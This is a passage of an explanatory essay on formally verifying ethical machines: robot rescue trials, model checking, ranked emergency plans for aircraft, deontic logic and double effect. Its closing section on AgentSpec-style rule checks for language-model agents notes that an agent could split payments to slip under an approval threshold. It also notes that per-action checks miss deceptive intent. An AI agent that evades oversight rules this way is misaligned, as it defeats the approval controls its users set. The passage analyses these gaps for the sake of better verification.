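The box means "always", B means "the robot believes", and the arrow means "if … then". The checker follows each of the four branches, tests the property, and returns to LOOK. The checker has already explored that state, so it can end the search, and the result holds for runs of any length.

If the programmer had put the rules in the opposite order, the robot would follow the path even when it believed there was also an obstacle, and the checker would report that run as a counterexample. Someone who tested the robot once with only an obstacle and once with only a path would have missed the mistake.

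The property is about what the robot believes, so if its camera fails to detect a glass door, the robot can drive into the door without violating the property.

The search also grows quickly. Two yes-or-no facts give four combinations, and each further fact doubles the number, so 16 facts give 65,536.

### Rebuilding the decision layer

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) wanted to apply model checking to the consequence engine. Their checker, AJPF, works on BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The Liverpool researchers had already used it on a program that ranks emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Dennis later worked on verifying HERA, a software library that judges whether actions are permissible.

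The robot's own program was unsuitable for model checking because it was written in Python and AJPF needs Java. Its scores could also take any value, which can make the number of states unlimited. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how the scores were replaced with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome is and who suffers it.

The new program works in two steps. First it asks a simulator for the outcomes of each available action. Then it goes down a list of those who might be harmed, with people first and the robot second. For each entry h on the list, it adds up the severity of the outcomes that an action a would have for h. It keeps the action only if no other available action has a lower total:

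Keep a if D(h, a) ≤ D(h, a′) for every other action a′

Here D(h, a) is the total severity for h. In the example with four moves, the totals for the person are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the program keeps only "ahead right". If the person were in no danger under any move, all four would pass this step, and the program would then choose the one safest for the robot.

The robot's interests count only when actions are equally good or bad for people. In a weighted sum, a big enough benefit to the robot could outweigh harm to a person unless the designers chose the weights carefully. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the strict order prevents a robot from coming slightly too close to someone, even to escape its own destruction. The program also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context.

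### What the checker proved

In one of their two checks, Dennis and colleagues ran the engine without any particular world around it. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot does. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts, so the checker had 65,536 combinations to cover. One of the properties it proved is:

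□[B(selected(a₁)) ∧ B(a₁ → human in hole) → B(a₂ → human in hole) ∧ B(a₃ → human in hole) ∧ B(a₄ → human in hole)]

Inside the brackets after B, the arrow links an action to its predicted outcome, and ∧ means "and". The formula means that if the engine selects action 1 and predicts that it will lead to a human falling, then it predicts a fall under the other three actions too. The engine therefore never selects an action it expects to end in a fall when it expects another action to avoid one. According to the open lab notebook of the Verifiable Autonomy project (2014), checking one of the engine's properties took almost two hours.

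The other check, which they had done first, put the engine into a grid of 5 by 5 squares with the hole in the center. The robot and two humans start along one side. In each time step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its destination, but it could not prove that the humans never fall. In some runs the hole lies between the robot and the second human, so the robot cannot reach that human in a straight line without falling in.

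So Dennis and colleagues proved something weaker. In a talk, Dennis said roughly that if the robot can find a safe path to a human whenever it believes that human is in danger, the human doesn't fall. In the formula printed in the paper, the condition is instead that the human is in danger, with a safe path available, at every moment from the start. No run meets this condition, because the robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until they have moved. A checker counts an "if … then" property as true when the "if" part never happens, so the printed formula would hold even for a robot that did nothing. This may be only a misplaced bracket, but it shows why someone has to read the formula as well as the checker's answer.

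### What the probabilistic check added

An ordinary model checker can show that a fall is possible but not how likely it is. Dennis and colleagues therefore exported the grid model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The final model had only 58 states and 72 transitions.

The first version of the program judged an action by its worst outcome, so it treated two humans in the hole as no worse than one. According to the project's notebook, PRISM calculated a 12.5% chance that the first human would fall and a 6.25% chance that both would fall. Dennis changed the program to add up the outcomes, so that it would save one human if it could not save both. Both probabilities dropped to zero.

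The paper reports that the second human still falls 71.9% of the time, but the query in the notebook shows that 71.9% is the probability that the second human never falls. The chance of a fall was therefore about 28%.

With this correction, the grid can be compared with the physical trials:

| Result for the two "humans" | 33 physical runs | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither falls | 9% | 72% |
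| One falls | 48% | 28% |
| Both fall | 42% | 0% |

The difference is largely due to how simple the model is. The robot in the model can cross the whole grid in one step, so it loses no time by changing direction and cannot lose both humans by dithering. The humans on the grid also move at random, while H and H2 drove steadily toward the hole. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their grid is much cruder than the arena. Its probabilities are useful for comparing two versions of a program, but not for predicting how often a real robot would succeed.

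### Faults that one method finds and the other misses

The property proved for the engine would not have revealed the dithering even if the engine had run on the physical robot, because it concerns one choice at a time. When H and H2 are in equal danger, heading for either is acceptable, and half a second later, so is heading for the other. Every choice can therefore satisfy the property while both robots end up in the hole. To catch this, the researchers would have needed a property about a whole sequence of choices, such as "if the robot has time to save someone, it eventually does", and a model in which moving takes time. The program's simulator handles one action at a time, which Dennis and colleagues list as a limitation.

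The proof also takes the robot's predictions as given. If the simulator predicts that a person will stop at the edge but the person walks on, the robot may do nothing to prevent the fall. The proved property would still be true, because the simulator didn't predict the fall. A trial tests prediction and choice together, along with the motors and the wireless connection.

But trials cover very few situations. All 33 runs of the third trial used nearly the same layout, and none had three people or two holes. Even a perfect record would leave room for doubt, because a robot that fails 9% of the time would still succeed in all 33 runs about one time in twenty. The checker went through every combination of outcomes for the four actions, including many that nobody would think to stage.

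Another problem is that the robot trials and the model checking used different programs. The e-pucks ran the Python version with weighted scores, while the checker examined the rebuilt version with strict priorities. The proof shows that the idea behind the robot is coherent, but the robot's own program could still have contained mistakes.

### Verifying and testing one architecture

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, closed much of this gap. They wrote the robot's decision-making module as a BDI agent in Python and built a tool that automatically translates it into a model for AJPF. The checker therefore examines the same rules that the robot uses, although in translation.

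Their robot also has a planner. In an article on Robohub, Winfield describes the earlier consequence engine as a governor that rules out actions. The robot, A, could still rescue H because its grid of moves happened to include places where it would be in H's way. In a larger space, no robot could simulate every possible move. In the new design, the robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks and a simulator predicts their results. If every task would bring a human too close to danger, the planner proposes three points on the human's path where the robot could step in. A recorder logs every belief, score and decision so people can later find out why the robot acted as it did.

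They used Asimov's three laws as the code of ethics, in order of priority: protect humans, obey them, protect yourself. They chose these laws for their simplicity and familiarity, but accept that the laws would make a poor code for real use.

The trials used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in a 3 by 2.5 meter arena. One robot played the human. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

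| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is A, and the human stands still | Went to B instead |
| The human orders it to go to A | Went to A |
| The human walks toward A, and the robot's goal is B | Blocked the human's way, then went to B |
| The human walks toward A after ordering the robot to go there | Blocked the human's way, then went to A |
| As in the third row, with extra rules for choosing where to step in | Stepped in later, directly on the human's path |

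The robot followed the laws in the right order each time. Bremner and colleagues describe one run of each situation, which they say is representative of several, and give no success rates. These trials therefore show how the robot works but are weaker evidence of its reliability than Winfield's 33 runs.

The robot trials exposed a timing fault. The simulator misjudged how long the robots would take to walk, so in the third situation the robot reached the human from the side instead of waiting in the human's path, but the human still stopped. In the fifth situation, an extra rule told the robot to prefer a point where it would have longer to wait if the human was still far from danger. The added time made up for the error, and the robot stepped into the human's path where it had planned to. However, the human came much closer to the dangerous object, and the researchers had to shrink the danger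 zone to fit the experiment into the arena.

The NAOs also walked very slowly, the "human" at about 2 centimeters per second and the ethical robot at 4. A person walking normally would cross the arena in about two seconds, but the robot reconsidered its plans only about once a second. Dennis and Fisher list such time pressure among the main practical problems for machines that reason about ethics.

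Bremner and colleagues turned each law into a property for the model checker to verify. The property for the second law is that if the robot chooses task 1 even though task 2 would bring it closer to where the human ordered it to go, then task 2 would put the human in more danger. The checker tried every possible result of comparing the tasks. The formula printed for the first law has the two tasks the wrong way round, which must be a misprint, since the checker would have rejected it.

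| Tasks to choose from | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, any comparison results | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three, consistent comparison results | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

One extra task makes such a difference because the program compares tasks in pairs. Each pair has three possible results on each of the three laws and two each on walking distance and waiting time, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Two tasks form only one pair, but three tasks form three pairs, which gives 108³, or about 1.26 million, combinations.

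Many of these combinations could never occur. In some, task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The program then has no best task and chooses none, so the checker quickly found a counterexample to the property that the robot always picks a task. Bremner and colleagues excluded these circular rankings, which they argue cannot arise from real distances, and the check then succeeded. They suggest that a monitor on the robot could check such assumptions while it runs and react if one fails.

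The verified cases don't quite match the trials. When the human walked toward object A, the robot chose among five tasks: the two objects and the three points from the planner. Bremner and colleagues consider it enough to check three tasks because the planner adds three, but the program also compares those three with the original two. The result very likely holds for five tasks, since the program picks the winner by the same pairwise comparisons, but the model checker did not cover that case.

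Bremner and colleagues believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, and note that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. They formally verified only its decision module. The simulator, the planner and the code that makes the robot walk were tested in the trials but not formally verified.

### Generating tests automatically

In Winfield's most informative trial, two robots needed help at once. A person had to think of that situation. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose software that would find such situations automatically. It would search for tests in which the system can clearly break an ethical rule, and for tests in which it has to choose between actions of similar ethical standing, as Winfield's robot did.

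The software would then score the system's behavior against an ethical model. In their example, a self-driving car meets an ambulance. Failing to give way has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. The car passes if its action is no more than a small margin ε worse than the best one available:

value of best action − value of actual action ≤ ε

Suppose the car blocks the ambulance because it would have to scrape another car to make room. Scraping the other car is the best action, with a value of −0.5, and blocking the ambulance has a value of −1. The gap is 0.5, so the car fails if ε is below 0.5. If making room would mean hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance is the best action, so the gap is 0 and the car passes.

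People also check the scoring. Ethicists or others with a stake in the system review some of the passes and failures and mark the results they disagree with. A learning program adjusts the ethical model to fit their corrections, and the cycle repeats until nobody finds another mistake. The people then agree with the scores, but the car may still be failing many of the tests. Each person or group can develop a separate model. A cyclists' association and a car maker, for instance, could compare the cases on which their models differ. Keeping the models separate avoids the averaging that critics of Delphi objected to.

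Adjusting the numbers will not fix every mistake. The example gives all damage to cars a value of −0.5, so a car that rams an occupied vehicle to let an ambulance through would pass. If an expert objects and the learning program changes the value to −1.5, that case correctly fails, but a car that blocks an ambulance to avoid a scratch now passes. The model has to distinguish scratches from crashes, and a person or a program has to detect that it doesn't.

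Experts' corrections can also be hard to turn into a model. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, the academics who reviewed the care robot's rules disagreed about a rule on greeting a patient and respecting privacy preferences. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, one thought it only reflected a legal requirement, and another proposed refining it with two complementary rules.

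Akintunde and colleagues present a plan and report no results, but others have built parts of such a system. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a method that does not need a complete scoring model. The method describes a simulated traffic scene in a special language, changes a detail to create a second scene, and checks whether the car's behavior in the two scenes is related in the expected way. In one scene, a car approaches a male and a female pedestrian. A tester could swap the two and require the car to behave the same way. This can expose unequal treatment without anyone deciding what the car ought to have done. However, a car that hit both pedestrians every time would also pass.

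Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, go further and learn what a person with a stake in the system cares about. One statistical model predicts the measurable results of a scenario, such as the fire damage when a drone takes part in a rescue. A second model learns which results the person prefers, from choices between pairs of outcomes. The program picks each new scenario by maximizing roughly this sum:

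information about results + information about preferences + predicted preference score

The first two terms favor scenarios that would give the models the most information, which matters when each simulation takes a lot of computing. In tests on power grids and fire rescue, the method generated up to twice as many of the best test cases as competing methods. The third term favors scenarios whose results the person would like, which helps find situations where a system does well. A tester looking for failures would have to reverse this term.

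GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made the choices between outcomes by following a written description of what the person is supposed to value. No experts took part. Using a language model is cheap and is a reasonable way to find out whether the search works. But Parashar and colleagues assume that the person's values stay fixed, and the language model applies whatever criterion it receives. A firefighter who looked at the same pairs might realize that the criterion was wrong, for example because it counted damaged buildings but ignored blocked escape routes. Akintunde and colleagues want people in the process to make such corrections.

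## Proofs about what a machine does when rules conflict

The rules a machine should follow can conflict. An aircraft may have to break an aviation rule to avoid a collision, and a software assistant may have to lie to spare someone's feelings. Designers can prepare for this by ranking the rules, so that the machine breaks the least important one first. Researchers can then try to prove that the machine follows the ranking. Some use model checking, as with the robot and the hole, and others use theorem proving.

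### An aircraft that runs out of plans

People expect a human pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air, aviation's traffic laws, when that is the only way to save a life. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an unmanned aircraft a limited version of this discretion. Their program, ETHAN, is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. In normal flight, it uses a library of plans that its designers assume are ethical and have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. It reasons about ethics only if no plan in the library applies or the plan it tried isn't working.

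The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the plan with the least serious violations. If that plan fails too, the agent picks again from the rest.

Dennis and colleagues start from four general concerns, in order of importance: not harming people, not harming animals, not damaging the aircraft and not damaging property. Designers have to make these concrete for each phase of flight, because moving ten meters to the left is usually harmless in the air but might hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground. Each concrete concern gets a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation.

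To compare two plans, the agent looks at the most serious violations first. If nₖ(p) is the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates, the intended rule amounts to this:

p is more ethical than q if, for some rank i, nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every k > i

People compare two numbers of equal length in the same way, starting with the leftmost digit and moving right only while the digits match.

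In one emergency, the aircraft is cruising when another approaches head-on, perhaps flown by a malicious or badly trained pilot. Under the Rules of the Air, the aircraft should turn right. It does, but the intruder stays on a collision course, and the only plan in the library is to turn right again. The agent therefore requests new plans and receives three. Colliding with another aircraft has rank 4, and colliding with objects on the ground has rank 3. Breaking the turn-right rule and flying below 500 feet both have rank 2.

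| Plan | Rank 4 violations | Rank 3 violations | Rank 2 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Return to base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency landing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows, read as numbers, are 001, 100 and 111. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest number, which is to turn left. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent chooses the lower-numbered of the two remaining plans. That plan is to return to base, and it works in this scenario.

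### What the model checker proved about ETHAN

For the proof, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. They checked one property for each of the four concerns. The property for objects on the ground (φ₃) is:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

Under φ₄, whenever the agent believes its chosen plan might hit something on the ground, it also believes every other untried plan might hit something on the ground or an aircraft. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. Together, the four properties mean that the aircraft risks a violation only when every other untried plan risks one at least as serious.

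That is slightly weaker than always choosing the best plan. Suppose a faulty agent turned left without success, then chose the emergency landing over returning to base. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft, a concern listed in all four properties, so all four would still hold. According to the paper, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. In the 2021 talk, Dennis describes a more general check of this kind, which used unnamed plans with every combination of violations.

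In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs come from the planner's labels, and in the original prototype the researchers wrote the planners by hand for each scenario. As with the robot and the hole, the proof takes this information as given.

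The ranking also depends on several simplifications. The designers must know every kind of situation in advance, and the aircraft must be in exactly one at a time. If two situations overlapped and had different second-ranked concerns, the agent could not compare those concerns. A plan's label also either lists a concern or omits it, so a slight risk of hitting one person counts as much as the near certainty of hitting ten.

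The agent's choice also depends on how finely the designers describe the concerns. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people or on an empty public road. Landing on the road or near the power lines would put critical infrastructure at risk, but landing near the power lines would also endanger objects on the ground, so the agent chooses the road. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, by Dennis and Fisher, retells this emergency using only the four general concerns. Both landings then violate the same single concern, damage to property, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Model checking would succeed with both sets of concerns, but only the more detailed set reliably keeps the aircraft away from the power lines.

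### Moral rules and the ethical rules that rank them

ETHAN considers ethics only when it chooses between emergency plans. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, wanted to turn a ranking into properties that an agent must satisfy at all times. They distinguish moral rules, which classify states as good or bad in a given context, from ethical rules, which set priorities between moral rules that conflict. These priorities can change with the circumstances.

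One of their examples is a self-driving car with two moral rules, caution and respect for other drivers:

- Caution: weather = ice → speed ≤ 30
- Respect: lane = highway → speed ≥ 80

On an icy highway the car can't satisfy both. Suppose the ethical rule puts caution first. Mermet and Simon's procedure then replaces the conflicting rules with three properties that never conflict:

1. If the road is icy, the car drives at 30 km/h or less.
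2. If the road is not icy and the car is on a highway, it drives at 80 km/h or more.
3. If both moral rules apply and some speed satisfies both, the car drives at such a speed.

On an icy highway, no speed satisfies both rules, so the third property requires nothing in that case. A car that stopped in its lane would meet all three properties, even though driving at 30 km/h would be more considerate. Under this procedure, a lower-priority rule has no influence if the car cannot fully satisfy it.

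Their main case study is about lying. Agent A proposes a meeting date to B and C. C can't come and has to give a reason. C should avoid hurting anyone and should tell the truth, and the ethical rule puts not hurting people first. There are four possible reasons, two of which would hurt A. From the properties, Mermet and Simon derive what C may tell A:

| C's true reason | What C may tell A |
|---|---|
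| C has a date with A's wife | C is sick, or C had an accident in B's car |
| C is sick | The truth |
| A is bad at organizing meetings | C is sick, or C had an accident in B's car |
| C had an accident in a car that B lent | The truth |

C lies only when the truth would hurt A. The only reason that would hurt B is the one about the car, so if C has a date with A's wife, C must give A a false excuse and tell B the truth. The false excuse may even be that C had an accident in B's car. The problem is that the definition of a hurtful answer covers only the effect on the person who hears it. A proof that C satisfies the properties would not reveal this problem.

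Mermet and Simon check an agent with their own method, GDT4MAS. The designer describes the agent's behavior as a tree of goals, with the main goal at the top and the ways of achieving it below. For example, an agent whose goal is to light a room first tries walking in, because a sensor should switch the light on. If the sensor fails, the agent uses the switch. Software turns the tree into small, separate statements called proof obligations, and a theorem prover tries to prove each one. If it proves them all, the agent's behavior, as described, always satisfies the required properties.

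Unlike a model checker, a theorem prover can prove a property without going through every possible state. For example, it can prove that a speed never exceeds 30 without trying each speed. But no automatic prover can settle every question in the logic that Mermet and Simon use. If their prover fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or the prover may just not have found a proof.

Mermet and Simon show which properties someone would have to prove about C, but they do not report a proof for an actual agent. Their procedure also deals with one variable at a time, so it can't yet handle a rule that limits a car's speed on ice according to how sharply the car is turning.

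### Hospital robots and the logic of obligation

Ordinary logic deals with what is true, and deontic logic adds symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that people choose an ethical code, write it in such a logic, and let a robot perform only the actions it can prove permissible. If the automatic prover can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends the action and people decide.

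Their example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then in the future. Robot R₁ looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R₂ looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R₁ could end its patient's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five other people (an action called *term*). R₂ could withhold the drug for a while to save the hospital money (*delay*).

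In the formulas below, ⊖R₁ means "R₁ ought to see to it that", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". There are four candidate codes:

| Code in symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| J → ⊖R₁ term | If J is in force, R₁ ought to end life support |
| O → ⊖R₂ ¬delay | If O is in force, R₂ ought not to delay the drug |
| J⋆ → J ∧ ⊖R₂ delay | If J⋆ is in force, so is J, and R₂ ought to delay the drug |
| O⋆ → O ∧ ⊖R₁ ¬term | If O⋆ is in force, so is O, and R₁ ought not to end life support |

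Bringsjord and colleagues also rate the four possible outcomes. The best, written (+!!), is that R₁ keeps life support on and R₂ gives the drug on time. With Δ meaning "sees to it that":

(ΔR₁ ¬term ∧ ΔR₂ ¬delay) → (+!!)

They then ask the prover, for each code, whether the best outcome follows. It follows only from O⋆, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that O⋆ is in force.
2. Then R₁ ought not to end life support, and O is in force too.
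3. Because O is in force, R₂ ought not to delay the drug.
4. The robots do what they ought to do, so R₁ keeps life support on and R₂ gives the drug on time.
5. That is the best outcome.

The most useful result is the prover's failure with O. O has no instruction for R₁, so nothing in it rules out R₁ killing a patient for organs. An administrator who read O on its own might still approve it, since it is a humane rule about pain relief. Anyone can see this gap when there are only two robots and two actions, but a prover could find gaps in a code with thousands of rules that no reader would notice.

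In the fourth step, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots fulfill every "stringent" obligation, meaning one that they are also obliged to have, and they treat the obligations in this proof as stringent. The proof therefore covers the ethical code but not the software that moves the robots. To guarantee how a real robot behaves, someone would also have to prove the fourth step.

### When someone has already broken a rule

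Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. Their method prevents robots from doing wrong, but the people who work with robots will sometimes fail in their own duties, and the robots must still act sensibly afterwards. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard this is for logic. Adapted to a hospital, the puzzle has four statements, in which ○ means "it ought to be that", *s* means that Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and *t* means that Jones tells the patient it will happen:

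1. ○s: Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t): It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t: If Jones doesn't operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient.
4. ¬s: Jones doesn't operate.

The situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that Jones ought not to. The logic does not allow both, so the statements contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove that ending a patient's life support is permissible because a surgeon had missed an operation.

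ETHAN avoids the problem because its concerns are not statements that must all be true. Violating one makes a plan worse but does not produce a contradiction. In later work, Bringsjord's group ties each obligation to a situation, so what Jones ought to do if the operation goes ahead does not contradict what Jones ought to do if it has not gone ahead.

### The principle of double effect as a set of proofs

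The later logic is the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do, along with a way of describing how events change the world over time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used it to formalize the principle of double effect. An action passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not forbidden.
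2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

The symbols for knowledge and intention need special treatment. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it appears, which would wrongly imply that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The group's theorem prover prevents this by temporarily replacing each statement about what someone knows or intends with a single symbol, so that the ordinary rules can't change anything inside the statement.

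The fourth condition requires a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether one effect is a means to another by deleting everything in the description that mentions the people or objects involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer happens, the first was a means to it.

They tried this on the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, with two people to save instead of five. Diverting the trolley would save the two even if no one were on the side track, so the death there is only a side effect. In the footbridge version, nothing would stop the trolley without the person on the footbridge, so the death is a means of saving them. Both actions meet the first three conditions, but only diverting the trolley meets the fourth. Checking the conditions took about a second in total.

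Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect". It fails in a different case, where a nurse catches an infection while fetching a drug that saves two patients. The infection doesn't help the patients. But the test deletes the nurse from the description, so nobody fetches the drug, and the infection counts as a means to saving them. The test should remove the harm and leave the person in place.

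The second and fourth conditions require a proof, but the first, as intended, requires only that no proof exists that the action is forbidden. The printed formula has an extra "not", which would let through the actions it should stop. The ban on intending harm works the same way as the intended first condition. Requiring only the absence of a proof is more lenient than the hospital robots' rule, under which an action needs a proof that it is permissible. It's also riskier, because an action would pass if the prover ran out of time before finding a harmful intention.

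Double effect also makes proof depend on the machine's inner workings. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with the principle. To tell them apart, a verifier must be able to see what each car intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a black box, a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. A verifier could ask the system what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer.

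They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been. Their version also treats every effect as certain. *Strength Factors* (2017) lets logics of this kind represent uncertainty. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) sketch an algorithm to automate more of the proofs in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*.

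### Divine commands and lethal robots

Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical theory to the people in charge of the robot. One candidate they mention is divine command theory, which holds that actions are obligatory or forbidden because God commands or forbids them. In 2012, Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor proposed a logic based on this theory for lethal military robots.

A proof in such a logic could show that a robot fires only when the encoded commands permit it, but not that God gave those commands or that the programmers interpreted them correctly. Believers have long disagreed about which commands God gave and how to interpret them.

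Secular codes have a similar problem. Some people have suggested programming weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions, so that the weapons would be morally superior to human soldiers. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so someone would have to write "excessive" as a formula before anyone could prove that a weapon complied. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses thought experiments from mathematical logic and computer science to explore whether there are also fundamental limits to how morally any machine can behave.

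### What is worth proving

The ideal would be to prove that a machine always does the right thing, but nobody can write that as a formula. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* proposes two more modest kinds of property, and Dennis had already listed a third in the 2021 talk:

- Correct use of the theory. Whatever rules or values the designers chose, the machine applies them properly. ETHAN's four properties are of this kind.
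- Basic safety and legal requirements. Some limits should hold whatever the ethical reasoning recommends.
- Right answers in set scenarios. People first agree on what the machine should do in a particular situation, then check that it does so in every variation. In one such check, the aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available.

Some researchers consider the last kind unnecessary. They argue that a machine is correct by construction if the people it affects can read and approve its rules. Dennis and Fisher answer with an example from their own work, a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire.

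The home's program applied the principle of double effect in the same way as the HERA library. It was dark, so the home had to turn on the lights before people could see to leave. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because electricity costs money, so turning on the lights and evacuating was worthwhile.

But having the lights on was a trivial bad effect and also the means by which people got out. The principle forbids using any bad effect, however small, as a means to a good one, so the program judged the evacuation impermissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version would have the same fault, because deleting the lights from the description also stops people from leaving.

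The designers wrote these rules and values themselves and still missed the problem. Someone approving them would have seen only sensible statements, such as that if the lights are on, people can see. The fault becomes obvious with a scenario property that Dennis and Fisher tried to verify: if there is a fire, the home always evacuates.

The researchers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The lights would then be a harmless means, and the electricity use a side effect. The home would evacuate its occupants, although nothing about the fire, the lights or anyone's values would have changed. Verdicts under this principle can therefore depend on how a programmer divides an event into parts, which is a good reason to test the program on plain cases.

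### Does a proof only move the ethical question?

A skeptic can object that proofs like these don't settle ethical questions. Someone still has to decide what goes in the specification, for example that hitting an aircraft is worse than hitting something on the ground, that sparing A's feelings matters more than honesty, or that electricity has a value of −1. The proof shows only that the machine follows the decision, not that the decision is right.

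The objection is right about proofs that a machine uses its theory correctly, as ETHAN's own paper accidentally demonstrates. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a crewed aircraft crosses ahead. The agent can turn left into the runway lights, turn right toward a member of the airport staff, or carry straight on. The paper's text ranks hitting the crewed aircraft as the most serious violation, so the agent turns left. But the printed code reverses the ranking, making hitting the crewed aircraft the least serious violation. If the agent used that ranking with the paper's rule for comparing plans, it would carry straight on.

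This is probably only a slip in the printed code. But a check that the agent always picks the best plan according to its own list would succeed with either list, because it doesn't test the ethical decision to rank people's lives above runway lights.

Scenario properties answer the objection better, because people can write them without looking at the rules. The property "an aircraft with failed brakes does not head for a crewed aircraft if it can turn left into the lights" would fail with the reversed list. The property about fires failed in the smart home. Both checks give evidence about the specification itself, because they compare the general rules with a separate judgment about a particular case.

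Those judgments are ethical too, so proof never removes the need for ethical judgment, but they are often much easier to make than judgments about general principles. Few people have a settled opinion on whether the principle of double effect is correct, while almost everyone would agree that a burning house should let its occupants out. Designers can therefore use scenario properties to test a general principle against cases that most people agree on. Scenario properties are less helpful when the case is disputed. They can't settle whether C should lie to A, for example, because people who disagree about the rule will also disagree about the case.

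Moving the question into the specification also lets people argue about the choice before the machine makes it. ETHAN's ranking for the runway is four lines long, so an airline, a regulator or a pilots' union can read it and object to it. They could not do that if the ranking were implicit in thousands of lines of program code. The smart home example shows, however, that being able to read the ranking is not enough.

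A specification may also change after someone has approved it. Dennis and Fisher imagine systems that learn their users' values and store them as explicit rules. Such a system could recheck itself against a standard set of scenarios after each change, and raise an alarm if its user's preferences had made its rules conflict with ordinary ethics. For instance, a home system that learned how much its owner hated wasting electricity would have to pass the fire scenario again.

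### Rule checks on language-model agents

Language-model agents, which can run code, send messages and control devices, are close to the black boxes that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought nobody could verify. One response is to check each action against formal rules before the agent can carry it out, ignoring how the agent chose it. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe a small programming language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers a check, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. For example, a rule could require the user's approval before an agent deletes any file outside its project folder.

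In tests by Wang and colleagues, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code. When OpenAI's language model o1 wrote the rules, they identified about 87% of the risky code and kept simulated self-driving cars from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios.

These are test results, not proofs about the agent. A proof about the checking program could show, at most, that no action gets through if it meets a rule's conditions. It wouldn't show whether the rules cover every harmful action, and the results suggest that they don't. It also wouldn't show whether a rule captures what its author meant. For example, an agent that needs approval for payments over $500 can make two payments of $300. Checking actions one by one also can't reveal what an agent intends, so it can't establish compliance with the principle of double effect. Two agents may propose the same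 email, one to inform a customer and the other to mislead them.

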